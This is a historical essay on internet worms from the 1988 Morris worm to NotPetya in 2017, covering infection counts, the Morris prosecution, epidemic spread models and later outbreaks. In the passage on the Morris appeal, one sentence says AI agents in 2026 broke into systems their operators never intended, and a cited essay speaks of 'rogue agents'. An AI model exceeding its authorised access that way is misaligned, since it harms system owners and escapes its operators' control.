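The usual figure of 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, goes back to a television interview. On Thursday evening a Boston news crew filmed two of MIT's computing managers, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller. They said the internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected about 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. The number of hosts came from a presentation to internet engineers the month before. *With Microscope and Tweezers* calls the infection rate "a pure guess", although it seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained that up to 6,000 machines would be infected if MIT's rate held across the internet. Others reported that the worm had hit at least 6,000.

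No one made an official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. There was little reason to treat MIT as typical. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in 12 hours, all against machines that were not vulnerable. SRI found the worm on between a third and a half of the computers it had shut down. Someone at Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on campus.

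A researcher at Harvard who questioned users over the internet told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 infected computers was a more accurate estimate. Spafford wrote soon after the event that the worm had affected "less than 5%" of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000. Fifteen years later, his *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gave 3,000 to 6,000, or 5 to 10 percent, citing "some estimates" without identifying them. If the report from Stanford was right, that campus alone had more than 1,250 infected machines, which makes the lowest of these numbers hard to believe. A total in the low thousands fits the evidence best. The figure of 6,000 is possible, but there has never been much evidence for it.

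Other estimates were more precise but no better founded. The abstract of Zalud's magazine article *Viruses* (1989) gives the wrong year for the worm and lists 6,200 infected computers and an estimated $96 million in disruption, or about $15,500 per computer. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated its loss at $100,000, mostly in staff time, which would cover only six or seven computers at that rate. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated $72,500. The Harvard researcher's range for the whole internet was $100,000 to $10 million, but the lower figure is too low if the two laboratories' estimates are right, because they total $172,500.

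Recent accounts still repeat the original guess. *The Morris Worm*, a page the FBI published for the thirtieth anniversary, says the worm infected 6,000 of 60,000 computers within 24 hours. *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988* (Toohey, 2025) gives the same figures and adds that Morris "brought the early Internet to its knees".

The worm infected computers attached to the networks, but the equipment that carried traffic between them kept working, contrary to the story that the whole internet was down for days. When someone wrote in 1998 that the internet had been virtually useless for a few days, Metzger replied that this had been true for only a day. Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening. Spafford has good grounds for describing disruption that lasted "many days", however. Most machines that had been off the network were back by the following Tuesday, but some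 sites stayed off for more than three weeks, mainly by choice, because their staff doubted that their systems were secure.

### What limited the harm

A Berkeley researcher estimated for GAO that about three quarters of the computers on the internet ran some kind of Unix. The worm's main program could run only on Sun 3 and VAX machines with Berkeley's version or a close relative, and its attack through finger worked only on the VAX. Default settings protected some of these machines. Digital Equipment Corporation, which made the VAX, sold its own Unix, Ultrix, without the finger service and with sendmail's testing option disabled. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that a wider variety of systems was probably good for the network. Spafford warned against deliberately making software incompatible, since administrators had been able to help one another largely because they ran the same systems.

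The worm carried no destructive instructions. It deleted only its own files, left existing ones unchanged, and did not send the passwords it had guessed back to Morris or try to gain an administrator's powers. But nobody knew this on Thursday morning, and many administrators feared that it was altering data or had left something behind to run later. Two people at MIT spent part of the day checking one computer before they were satisfied that the worm had not modified any files on it. Metzger recalls that most people simply turned everything back on once the analysts had established that the program contained nothing malicious. Experts told GAO that with small changes the same program could have erased files or altered them unnoticed for weeks.

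The faulty check for existing copies did most of the damage, but it also helped the defenders. People at Berkeley and Utah found the worm within hours because reinfection had slowed their machines. For this reason, Eichin and Rochlis thought reinfection was critical to the worm's eventual failure.

All the sites that responded quickly and came to understand the worm had the Unix source code, and universities did better than companies and government agencies. The sites that succeeded had few special tools and did most of the analysis by hand. At the official review the following week, participants gave most of the credit to an informal network of Unix experts who already knew and trusted one another and shared what they found. Many other sites had bought their systems without source code and had to wait for the manufacturer to supply patches. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers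 had reportedly still not supplied them for sendmail and finger.

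## Blame, intent and law, 1988 to 1991

On Saturday 5 November 1988, three days after the worm appeared, the New York Times named Robert Morris as its author. His father was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, which hosted the official review the following Tuesday. Over the next months people argued about how to divide the blame among Morris, the vendors who had sold software with known weaknesses, and the administrators who had left those weaknesses open.

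### Author, vendors or administrators

Some people thought Morris had done the internet a service. Several manufacturers had kept selling systems with weaknesses that had already been reported, and his worm got the two software flaws patched within days. A malicious program could have done far more harm. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay by a historian of hacking, some experts told the Wall Street Journal they would hire him. A Washington Post reader found it ironic that vendors blamed Morris for holes they had shipped. Spafford came across people who wanted to reward Morris and punish the vendors and operators, whose carelessness had supposedly invited the abuse.

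The talk of hiring Morris annoyed others. That November, the Usenet post *a holiday gift from Robert "wormer" Morris* held up as a better example a man who had published advice on avoiding a common security hole without attacking anybody's machines. The writer thought Morris deserved prison more than a job.

Spafford objected mainly to blaming the sites. He compared it to blaming an arson victim because "she didn't build her house of fireproof metal". Many sites had bought complete systems without source code and employed nobody who could modify them. Others ran specialised software or could not afford new versions. He also warned that excusing vandals who said they had meant no damage might encourage others.

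The comparison is a persuasive defence of the people who bought the systems, but not of the companies that built them. Those vendors argued that fixes were hard to issue. Officials of one major vendor told GAO that they sold three or four kinds of computer, each with several versions of Unix, so a single fix could mean about 12 different patches. They had to check each patch for new security holes, and they did not always know who their customers were. Sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Some vendors therefore held fixes for the next software release, which could take up to nine months.

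Administrators had excuses too. Many were researchers who looked after the computers part-time, and they distrusted new releases because these often brought new errors. Some sites did not know who their system managers were. But sites could ban dictionary words as passwords without a vendor's help, and an official at the National Science Foundation told GAO that too few sites took such basic precautions.

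Two break-ins soon after the worm show that either a site's administrators or its vendor could be responsible for an open hole. In October 1988, Berkeley had sent out a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program. Administrators at MITRE installed it on many computers but not on the one that intruders later entered. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory patched its machines that ran Berkeley's Unix, but the vendor of its other machines had not supplied a patch, and the laboratory had to wait for one because it lacked the source code. Intruders got in there as well. These break-ins also weaken the claim that Morris had done a service, since a known hole stayed open at two major sites after the worm made headlines.

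Vendors and administrators could have done more, but neither had released the worm. It was harder to judge someone who had released it deliberately but apparently had not meant it to do much harm.

### The Cornell commission

Cornell investigated first. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reported the findings of a six-member commission that included two computer scientists and a law professor. The members interviewed people at Cornell and Harvard and examined Morris's files and telephone records. On his lawyer's advice, Morris declined to speak to them. They could not reach his friend Paul Graham, who had asked Morris by mail a week before the worm whether there was "any news on the brilliant project".

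The commission concluded that Morris had acted alone. It called the worm "a juvenile act" and found that he had shown "reckless disregard" of its probable consequences. Recklessness lies between intending harm and causing it purely by accident. The members could only guess at his purpose, and thought he might have been too absorbed in his creation to have a clear one.

They rejected the argument that Morris had done a service. People already knew that Unix had many security flaws, they wrote, so exploiting them took neither genius nor heroism. Any gain in public awareness was accidental, they added, and society does not excuse burglary just because it makes people worry about security. This is a good answer to anyone who wanted to reward Morris. But it also counts against the vendors that they knew about the flaws and had not repaired them.

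The commission was more lenient about Morris's silence, and found it hard to fault him for not reporting the flaws he discovered. At universities and vendors, some people wanted Unix flaws reported, while others feared that reports would help intruders. Morris had explored the subject with "no clear ground rules" and no clear guidance from his teachers or fellow students. The members thought that keeping quiet might have seemed to him the most responsible course. Reporting might not have achieved much, judging by the response to the Santa Cruz administrator's warning about finger.

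The members wanted research computing to stay open despite the worm. They wrote that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky", since such walls would also obstruct the flow of information. They preferred to keep trusting users and to condemn anyone who abused that trust. This could work among colleagues who valued one another's good opinion. By late 1988, however, the internet had an estimated half a million users, and Stoll's intruder in Germany had shown that some people who could reach it did not belong to that community.

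Cornell suspended Morris for at least a year and later refused to readmit him. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* summarized the commission's view that the worm was the work of neither a genius nor a criminal. Nine months later, a jury convicted Morris.

### *United States v. Morris*

It was not obvious beforehand that Morris had committed a federal crime. GAO found that no federal law dealt specifically with programs like his. The closest was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which nobody had yet used in such a case. The act did not define "access", so it was unclear whether a program that arrived by mail, which anyone could send, had entered without authorisation. It was also unclear whether slowing a computer down counted as preventing its use.

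Prosecutors charged Morris with a felony under the act. The provision covered anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorisation and thereby damaged information or prevented authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000 within a year. These included computers used by the government and banks, and any computer involved in an offence that crossed state lines. Morris did not deny writing and releasing the worm, but argued that he had not intended any damage and that the losses were below the threshold. A jury in Syracuse convicted him on 22 January 1990. The maximum sentence was five years in prison. The judge gave him three years' probation, a $10,050 fine and 400 hours of community service, and ordered him to pay for his own supervision.

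Morris appealed, and in *United States v. Morris* (1991) the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted that he had tried to keep the worm unobtrusive. He had wanted to prevent copies from piling up, and had expected each machine's routine shutdown every week or two to clear any that did. As Spafford had guessed, the one-in-seven rule was a precaution against administrators who might fake a running copy. But Morris had underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine.

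Morris's lawyers argued that the word "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as to the access. A Senate report gave them some support, describing the provision as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data. The government replied that a comma separated the two parts of the provision. The judges did not think a comma could settle the matter, so they looked at how Congress had changed the law. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before the access and again before the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally" and used the word only once, before the access. Congress had chosen the stricter word to protect people who opened someone else's files by mistake, a concern about access rather than damage. The judges concluded that prosecutors had to prove Morris intended to gain unauthorised access, but not that he intended to cause harm.

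Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his authorised access, which this provision did not punish. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone with such an account could send mail to other hosts or look people up with finger. The judges answered that he had not used the mail program or finger in a way related to its "intended function". The worm had also guessed passwords on computers where he had no account, and his accounts elsewhere did not protect him when he broke into those, just as a Labor Department employee could be guilty of breaking into an FBI computer.

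The "intended function" test matters for the dispute about vendors because it meant that a careless default did not amount to permission. Sendmail's testing option worked as its programmer intended, and some vendors had delivered it switched on, but the judges looked at what a mail program is for rather than at everything it allowed people to do. They saw no need to define "authorisation", which they considered an ordinary word. The law professor Orin Kerr later pointed out in *Cybercrime's Scope* that most computer crime laws do not define "access" either. Sending an email causes the recipient's system to receive and process something, though the sender has not entered that system in any everyday sense. Morris's conduct was so blatant that the vagueness did not help him, but milder cases could be much harder to decide.

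The ruling on intent was the important part of the case for unintended harm. Most of the disruption came from Morris's miscalculation, and prosecutors would have struggled to prove that he wanted it. He conceded that his conduct fell under a lesser provision, a misdemeanour that covered trespass on government computers. Damage was the main difference between that offence and the felony, so harm that he may never have intended could turn a misdemeanour into a felony. In practice, people who broke into other people's computers also bore the risk that their programs would go wrong, however harmless they had tried to make them.

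The ruling depended on someone having intended to gain access. Shoch and Hupp's runaway worm had crashed 100 computers at Xerox, but it used only machines set up to accept it, so the same reasoning would probably not have made them liable. The judges also did not have to consider a program that broke in somewhere its operator had never intended, as AI agents did in 2026.

One can object that a felony conviction then depends partly on luck. If Morris had estimated the rate of reinfection correctly, the same trespass might have caused too little loss for a felony charge. Spafford, who had opposed excusing him in 1989, came to think the penalty too harsh. Twenty years after the worm, he suggested in Computerwoche's *Where is Robert Morris now* that a misdemeanour charge might have been better and that Morris deserved to be considered for a pardon. By then Morris had a productive career and had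 never tried to profit from the incident.

In 2003 Spafford judged the deterrent effect of Morris's conviction to be "minimal, at best". He counted fewer than a dozen people convicted of crimes related to malicious software, although tens of thousands of viruses and worms had been written since 1988. Investigations were difficult and expensive, and some countries had no law against releasing such programs.

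### Who was in charge of security

In June 1989, before Morris was indicted, GAO reported that nobody was in charge of the internet. More than 500 networks each ran their own affairs, and security was largely up to the sites that owned the hosts. GAO explained that the internet's early managers had believed each site could best judge how much security it needed. Without a central authority, people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. A new response team funded by DARPA could now give advice, but it had no authority to enforce it.

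GAO wanted the president's science adviser to bring together the agencies that paid for the research networks. The group would set security policy for the whole internet and find ways to involve software vendors. GAO thought it could address the need for a policy on fixing software flaws better than individual sites could. The adviser's office did not intend to follow the recommendation. GAO's online record of the report, *Computer Security* (1989), lists the recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented".

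The Internet Activities Board, a group of technical leaders concerned with the network's standards, had already responded in January 1989 with *Ethics and the Internet* (RFC 1087). The board called access to the internet a privilege and condemned anyone who purposely sought unauthorised access, disrupted the network, wasted its resources, destroyed the integrity of information or compromised users' privacy. It added that negligence in internet-wide experiments was "irresponsible and unacceptable". This covered people who caused harm unintentionally, even researchers who had permission to experiment.

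The statement supplied some of the ground rules that the Cornell commission found missing. A student in Morris's position could now read that he must not run such an experiment carelessly, but he could not learn from it where to report a flaw or what would happen if he reported one. The board could not impose penalties. It planned to look for technical ways to make the internet more resistant to disruption, but warned that security could be very expensive and could restrict the flow of information. It wrote that users were ultimately responsible for the health of the internet, and did not mention any duty of vendors.

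Vendors therefore had much the same incentives as before the worm. They paid for patches, while their customers bore most of the losses from a break-in. They cared about their reputation for quality, but that also gave them a reason to test patches longer before release. Two bills before Congress in 1989 would have let victims sue, but both were aimed at people who sabotaged computers or planted harmful programs, not at companies that sold flawed software. The group GAO proposed might have put some pressure on vendors, but the White House did not set it up.

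Public pressure fell mainly on users. The computer scientist Peter Denning (1989) described a sharp public reaction that had become a demand for "user awareness and accountability". This demand seems to have faded too. Steve Bellovin, who was developing an early firewall at Bell Labs when the worm struck, recalled in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that hardly anyone except those who already cared paid much attention to network security again until the mid-1990s. In 2003 Spafford found that Windows still came with network services running that most customers did not need. The usual explanation was that switching them off would bring too many complaints and requests for help. Spafford thought vendors had left sendmail's testing option on in 1988 for much the same reason.

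## Worms that spread faster than people could respond, 1989 to 2004

The next two worms spread on a network outside the internet, and people still had time to respond to them. On 22 December 1988, someone released a worm from a university computer in Switzerland onto an international network that used DECnet, the protocols of the computer maker DEC. Sisson (1989), who managed security for NASA's part of the network, reported that about 6,000 computers received the worm but only a small percentage ran it. Someone detected it on NASA's part within ten minutes of its release.

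In October 1989 a similar worm called WANK, for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", attacked the same network. CERT, the response team that DARPA had funded after the Morris worm, heard about it from NASA's network controllers on 16 October. Four days later CIAC, the US Energy Department's response team, issued a bulletin, *Tools available to check the spread of the "WANK" Worm* (1989), which reported 60 to 70 infected systems and said the spread appeared to be slowing.

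WANK got in through badly chosen passwords, much as the Stanford intruder had in 1986. It mailed somebody a notice of each successful break-in and left an account open for later use, so removing the program was not enough. Kevin Oberman, whose advice CIAC passed on, told managers to make sure every account had a password that differed from the account's name.

WANK also displayed messages saying that it was deleting the user's files. According to Purdue cyberTAP's *The Mystery of the WANK Worm*, it deleted nothing, and the real losses came from users' attempts to save their systems. These users took for granted that a message on the screen described what the computer was doing. The same page says the worm could not do any damage, which understates the harm, because CERT found that it had left security holes open.

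### Email worms

Melissa (1999) and ILOVEYOU (2000) spread as email attachments. When someone opened the attachment, the program mailed copies of itself to people in that person's address book, so the message came from somebody they knew. Like the Christmas Tree program of 1987, both programs needed a person to open them, so they were not quite worms by Spafford's definition, although most people call them worms.

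Far more people had email by the time the Melissa and ILOVEYOU worms appeared. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the number of infected systems at roughly 100,000 for Melissa and 50 million for ILOVEYOU. Both did harm by generating huge amounts of email, and ILOVEYOU also corrupted documents. Writing ILOVEYOU took about two weeks of one person's work, according to an estimate the paper cites. Of the 13 major worms the paper lists from 1999 to 2004, ten spread at least partly by email.

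Patches could do little about this because the software mostly worked as its makers intended. Mail programs let other programs on the same computer send messages in the user's name, and recipients still trusted a familiar sender, as they had in 1987.

Email worms still could not spread until people read their messages. Moore, Shannon and colleagues point out in *Internet Quarantine* that a worm that needs no human help typically spreads many orders of magnitude faster than a virus that does, while people clean up after both at roughly the same rate. Code Red was the first worm to demonstrate this on the scale of the commercial internet.

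### Code Red, July 2001

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software, which, like finger in 1988, did not check the length of incoming requests. The security company eEye announced the flaw on 18 June 2001. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, dates Microsoft's patch to 26 June, which gave administrators 23 days to install it before the main outbreak.

They also had a warning when a first version of the worm appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly because of a programming mistake. Each copy should have attacked its own random list of addresses, but all copies worked through the same lists, so they kept returning to machines that were already infected or could not be infected. On 13 July, two eEye researchers received records of the attacks and worked through the night analysing the program. A version without the mistake began to spread on 19 July at about 10:00 UTC.

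Moore and colleagues measured the outbreak by monitoring a large block of internet addresses that hardly any computers used. Almost nobody had a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so a machine that repeatedly tried to was probably infected. They counted 359,104 infected machines in less than 14 hours, about six times the number of machines on the whole internet in 1988. At the peak, the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute. It stopped at midnight only because its author had programmed it to.

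They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for the cost of Code Red and a later worm that used the same flaw. Halstead and Righetti distrust published damage figures for worms of this period because many came from media sites and consultancies that didn't explain their methods and may have had reasons to exaggerate. The number of infected machines is much better evidence of the size of the Code Red outbreak.

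The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the afternoon and evening as people went home. Moore and colleagues suspected that many of these machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Such users were unlikely to look for a patch.

Even a widely reported outbreak did not make people patch quickly. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day. The share with the patch grew by only about 1.5 percent a day until the end of the month, although the news media were predicting that the worm would start spreading again on 1 August. It did, and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. The patched share rose substantially only after the worm returned, from 32 to 64 percent.

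### The epidemic equation

Code Red's growth followed a pattern that epidemiologists had long known from infectious diseases. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described it with the standard equation

di/dt = K i(1 − i)

Here i is the proportion of vulnerable machines that are infected, t is time, and di/dt is the rate at which that proportion grows. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start, when almost all the others are still uninfected. The factor 1 − i is the proportion still uninfected.

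The equation comes from counting new infections. If N machines are vulnerable and a proportion i of them are infected, there are N × i infected machines. Each one reaches K vulnerable machines an hour, but only a proportion 1 − i of those are still uninfected, so it infects K(1 − i) new machines an hour. Together, the infected machines infect N × i × K(1 − i) machines an hour, and dividing by N gives the equation.

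At first i is tiny and few machines are searching, so the worm infects few new machines. But every new victim joins the search, so the number of infected machines multiplies by the same factor over each equal stretch of time. Growth is fastest when half the vulnerable machines are infected. After that, more and more attempts reach machines that already have the worm, and growth slows until hardly any vulnerable machines remain.

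Moore, Shannon and Brown found that a K of 1.6 an hour fitted Code Red reasonably well. Starting from one infected machine among 360,000 vulnerable ones, the equation gives about 25 infected machines after two hours, 600 after four and 14,000 after six. An administrator who noticed the worm at six hours, when it was on one vulnerable machine in 25, would have had two hours before it reached half of them and four before it reached 96 percent. The equation also predicts a peak of 2,400 new infections a minute, not far from the roughly 2,000 that the researchers measured.

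The equation fits well considering that it assumes worms choose their targets at random, every infected machine searches equally fast, and nobody repairs or disconnects anything during the outbreak. It can also mislead when people use it to estimate the number of vulnerable machines from a worm's growth. Code Red grew more slowly on 1 August, and Staniford and colleagues estimated from this that fewer than 40 percent of the original machines were still vulnerable. That estimate is hard to reconcile with 275,000 new infections, or with the daily tests, in which about two thirds of machines were still unpatched just before the worm returned.

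### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 universal time on Saturday 25 January 2003, about half past midnight on the US east coast. It attacked Microsoft's database software, exploiting another failure to check incoming requests. David Litchfield, a security researcher, had discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before anyone announced the flaw, which gave administrators about six months to install it.

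The Slammer worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They considered this a minimum because a flaw in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever contacting the addresses they were monitoring.

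Slammer differed from Code Red in how fast each copy could search for new machines. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, and made about 11 attempts a second. Slammer fit in a single message that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average at the start.

A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. Both worms searched among about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, one address in 12,000 was a target for Code Red, so a copy making 11 attempts a second would find one every 18 minutes. Slammer's targets were rarer, about one address in 57,000, but a copy making 4,000 attempts a second would still find one every 14 seconds. The measured growth implied about 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer, so both estimates are within roughly a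 factor of two. The Slammer estimate would fit better if there were more vulnerable machines than the 75,000 that Moore and colleagues could count.

The published measurements put the doubling time at 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer. At that rate, Code Red would take about 18.5 doublings, or roughly 11 hours, to spread from one machine to 359,000. Slammer would take a little over 16 doublings, or about 2 minutes and 18 seconds, to spread from one machine to 75,000.

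These times equal 1/K, the time one infected machine needs at the start to find one victim. The actual doubling time early in the outbreak is shorter, because victims begin searching as soon as they are infected. In the equation it is about 0.69/K, or 26 minutes for Code Red and 6 seconds for Slammer. Steady doubling also ignores the slow final stage, and the two errors nearly cancel out. For Code Red, the equation gives eight hours to infect half the machines and another three to infect almost all the rest, so 11 hours is still a fair estimate for the whole outbreak.

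For Slammer, the equation predicts 90 percent infection in just under two minutes, but it took up to ten because the worm clogged the network it was using to spread. At 4,000 attempts a second each, 75,000 infected machines would have made 300 million attempts a second. The actual total levelled off at about 55 million after about three minutes, because the connections could not carry more. Infected machines at the same site shared one link to the internet, so each new infection added less to the search. Some networks failed under the load, which cut off any infected machines behind them.

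Slammer contained no destructive instructions, and like the Morris worm it did harm by overloading systems. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and the loss of data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. In most cases, a few infected machines had flooded their own site's connection or crashed its network equipment. People who had installed the patch could therefore still lose their connection if others at their site had not installed it.

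Administrators responded quickly by the standards of 1988, and many sites were blocking the worm's messages within an hour. Conditions for blocking were almost ideal because the messages were easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed for anything else. If the worm had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic might have done more harm than the worm. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infected machines, because the worm had reached nearly every vulnerable machine before anyone put the first filter in place.

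### Blaster, August 2003

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft announced a flaw in a standard component of Windows and released a patch. Ten days later, somebody published a working attack. The Blaster worm, which copied part of that attack, appeared on 11 August, 26 days after the patch.

The number of machines infected with Blaster doubled about every nine minutes in the worm's first few hours. At that rate it would have infected 100,000 machines in two and a half hours, but growth slowed before then. Monitors of unused internet addresses detected about 106,000 infected addresses on the busiest day. The true number may have been far higher. Microsoft later reported that its removal tool had helped to clean eight million computers in January 2004, and the monitors had detected no sign of the worm from nearly 95 percent of the networks on the internet. It is unclear whether most of those networks were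 clean or the monitors could not detect their infections.

Blaster's activity began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak and then halved about every 12 hours as people patched or disconnected their machines. The decline stopped after about four days. A year later, the worm was still trying to spread from tens of thousands of small networks, most of which had not been part of the original outbreak. Some owners had evidently never noticed that their computers were infected. Nineteen research universities spent an average of about $300,000 each over five weeks cleaning up Blaster and its variants.

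### How much time there was to respond

In November 1988, people could still usefully warn one another by telephone and mailing list. Bostic's first patch came about 13 hours after the worm ran at Cornell, but sites that received it could still close a hole before the worm arrived or returned. An administrator who received a call 15 minutes after Slammer started could only have helped clean up.

*Internet Quarantine* estimates how fast a response would have had to be. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red on an internet where every uninfected host took part in a defence system and received each warning at the same moment. To keep the worm to 1 percent of vulnerable machines for 24 hours, the system had to react within 20 minutes of each infection if hosts blocked messages from known infected addresses. If hosts could recognise the worm's messages from any address, the system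 had two hours from the first infection.

Even with the better method, defenders had only two minutes to respond to a worm that made 1,000 attempts a second. Slammer searched four times as fast but had about a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find. These differences nearly cancel out, so two minutes is a reasonable estimate for Slammer too. Less complete defences did worse. If only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, a worm making 100 attempts a second would still reach 18 percent of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted. Moore and colleagues concluded that any useful system would have to work automatically, since people take days to develop and test a patch.

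People got faster at cleaning up after worms, helped by the spread of response teams after 1988, but this did not stop the infections. eWeek's *Sasser* quotes a Microsoft manager's estimate that recovery took 38 days after Blaster but only five after Sasser, a 2004 worm that infected between half a million and a million systems.

People were also slow to install patches before an outbreak. Code Red, Slammer and Blaster all used flaws that had been patched between three weeks and six months earlier, so anyone who installed patches within a fortnight would have been safe from all three. Even that would have been too slow for the Witty worm, which appeared in March 2004. It attacked a brand of firewall software, which is meant to block unwanted connections, one day after the maker announced the flaw and supplied a fix. Witty infected roughly 12,000 computers, whose owners had taken more care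 over security than most. It reached nearly all of them within 45 minutes and then gradually overwrote their disks.

Protection therefore had to be in place before an outbreak, and preferably before anyone announced the flaw. It also had to work for people who did not know what software they were running, so it could not depend on each owner installing a patch in time. Microsoft could reach these people through its default settings. In 2004 it released an update to Windows XP that came with an improved firewall already turned on, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*.

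## Later worms and the trust they used, 2008 to 2026

Large worms became much rarer once Windows computers had protections on by default. Of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti list between 1999 and 2023, only four appeared after 2004. Microsoft responded to the worms by starting a regular schedule of patches in 2003, and the next year it made automatic patching the default in Windows XP. The share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5 to 90 percent. Mail filters also improved, which helped because most of the earlier worms had spread by email.

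A few worms still infected hundreds of thousands or millions of machines. They got in through computers and devices that lacked the new defaults, or through something the defaults did not check, such as a supplier's update or a developer's credentials.

### Conficker, 2008

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. At the end of December, the worm's creators added two more ways to spread, through infected USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. A firewall at the edge of an office network did little against either, because people carried the sticks inside and computers on the network accepted connections from each other.

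Conficker infected about ten million systems. Each copy tried to contact its authors every day at a long list of new web addresses. The Conficker Working Group, formed by defenders, registered or blocked most of these addresses first, largely cutting the authors off. In April 2009 the authors still managed to install a fake antivirus program on some machines, and nearly a million people paid $50 to $100 for it. The authors otherwise made little use of the infected machines, apparently because the worm had attracted too much attention from police and security researchers.

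Cutting off the worm's authors did not remove it from infected computers, and nearly a million still had it six years later. Several countries had set up centres to help people remove such programs, but Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found no visible effect from the centres. Infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP machines. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm without an operator was not worth contacting customers about. But other malicious programs could get in through the same weaknesses, and some of the infected machines were also part of a later criminal network.

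### Mirai, 2016

By 2016 many homes and small businesses had security cameras, video recorders and routers connected to the internet. Manufacturers often gave every unit of a model the same login name and password, assuming that the owner would change them or that no stranger would try them. Stoll's intruder had tried manufacturers' default passwords by hand in 1986.

A program called Mirai built a botnet, a group of infected machines that someone controls remotely, by trying a list of 62 factory logins on devices all over the internet. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed it for seven months, mainly by monitoring unused internet addresses, as Moore and colleagues had done for Code Red. The paper calls Mirai "worm-like". Infected devices found new victims by themselves, but a separate central program then installed Mirai on them, so it falls slightly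 short of Spafford's definition of a worm.

Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. By the study's measure, it doubled about every 75 minutes, half as fast as Code Red. The devices' limited computing power and slow connections may explain the difference. The number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of the autumn. It briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, after someone added an attack on a flaw in home routers. Mirai's source code had been public since September, and several groups were running competing versions.

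The operators used the devices to flood other people's systems with traffic, so the devices' owners had little reason to notice. In September 2016 an attack on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs reached 623 gigabits a second, among the largest on record at the time. In October another attack disrupted Dyn, whose service helped browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix or Twitter.

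By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had many of the vulnerable routers, could patch them automatically. Elsewhere, the decline was concentrated in a few networks. Infections fell by between 80 and 98.5 percent at three providers in Latin America and Vietnam, which together accounted for about 30 percent of the total decline. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that some providers had acted, though they could not confirm it.

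"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" attributes the outbreak to manufacturers who had ignored what the makers of desktop systems learned from the worms of the early 2000s. A few companies control the most sensitive software on personal computers and phones, and they can patch it with little effort from the owner. The cameras and routers that Mirai infected came from dozens of manufacturers, many had no automatic updates, and nobody had a reliable way to contact their owners. Even a different random password for each unit would have stopped the original version of Mirai, and some countries now ban shared passwords.

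### WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

The two big worms of 2017 used an attack that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed against a flaw in Windows. The attack needed no action by the user. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on it, and the agency used it secretly for at least five years. Microsoft could not fix the flaw during that time because nobody had reported it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack. Microsoft had already released a patch, about two months before the first worm appeared.

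WannaCry, which investigators attributed to North Korea, began to spread in May 2017. It encrypted people's files and demanded payment to restore them. Within eight hours it had infected more than 230,000 systems, including many in England's National Health Service.

Before encrypting any files, WannaCry checked whether a nonsensical web address led to a live page, and if it did, the program left the files alone. Seven hours into the outbreak, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee, and most of the damage stopped. Halstead and Righetti consider this stop a mistake by WannaCry's programmers, unlike the emergency stop that Shoch and Hupp deliberately built into their worm. Infected machines that could not reach the address went on encrypting files. Some were behind firewalls that blocked the connection, and some internet providers may have blocked the address because they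 thought it was part of the attack.

NotPetya followed in June. Russia had aimed it at Ukraine. The attackers broke into the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes and had good reason to trust, and sent the worm to its customers as an update. Customers were infected by installing updates, which security experts had spent 16 years urging people to do promptly. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread using the leaked NSA attack and credentials it found on infected machines. The credentials also let it into computers that had Microsoft's patch, much as the Morris worm had used guessed passwords to enter machines where its other attacks failed.

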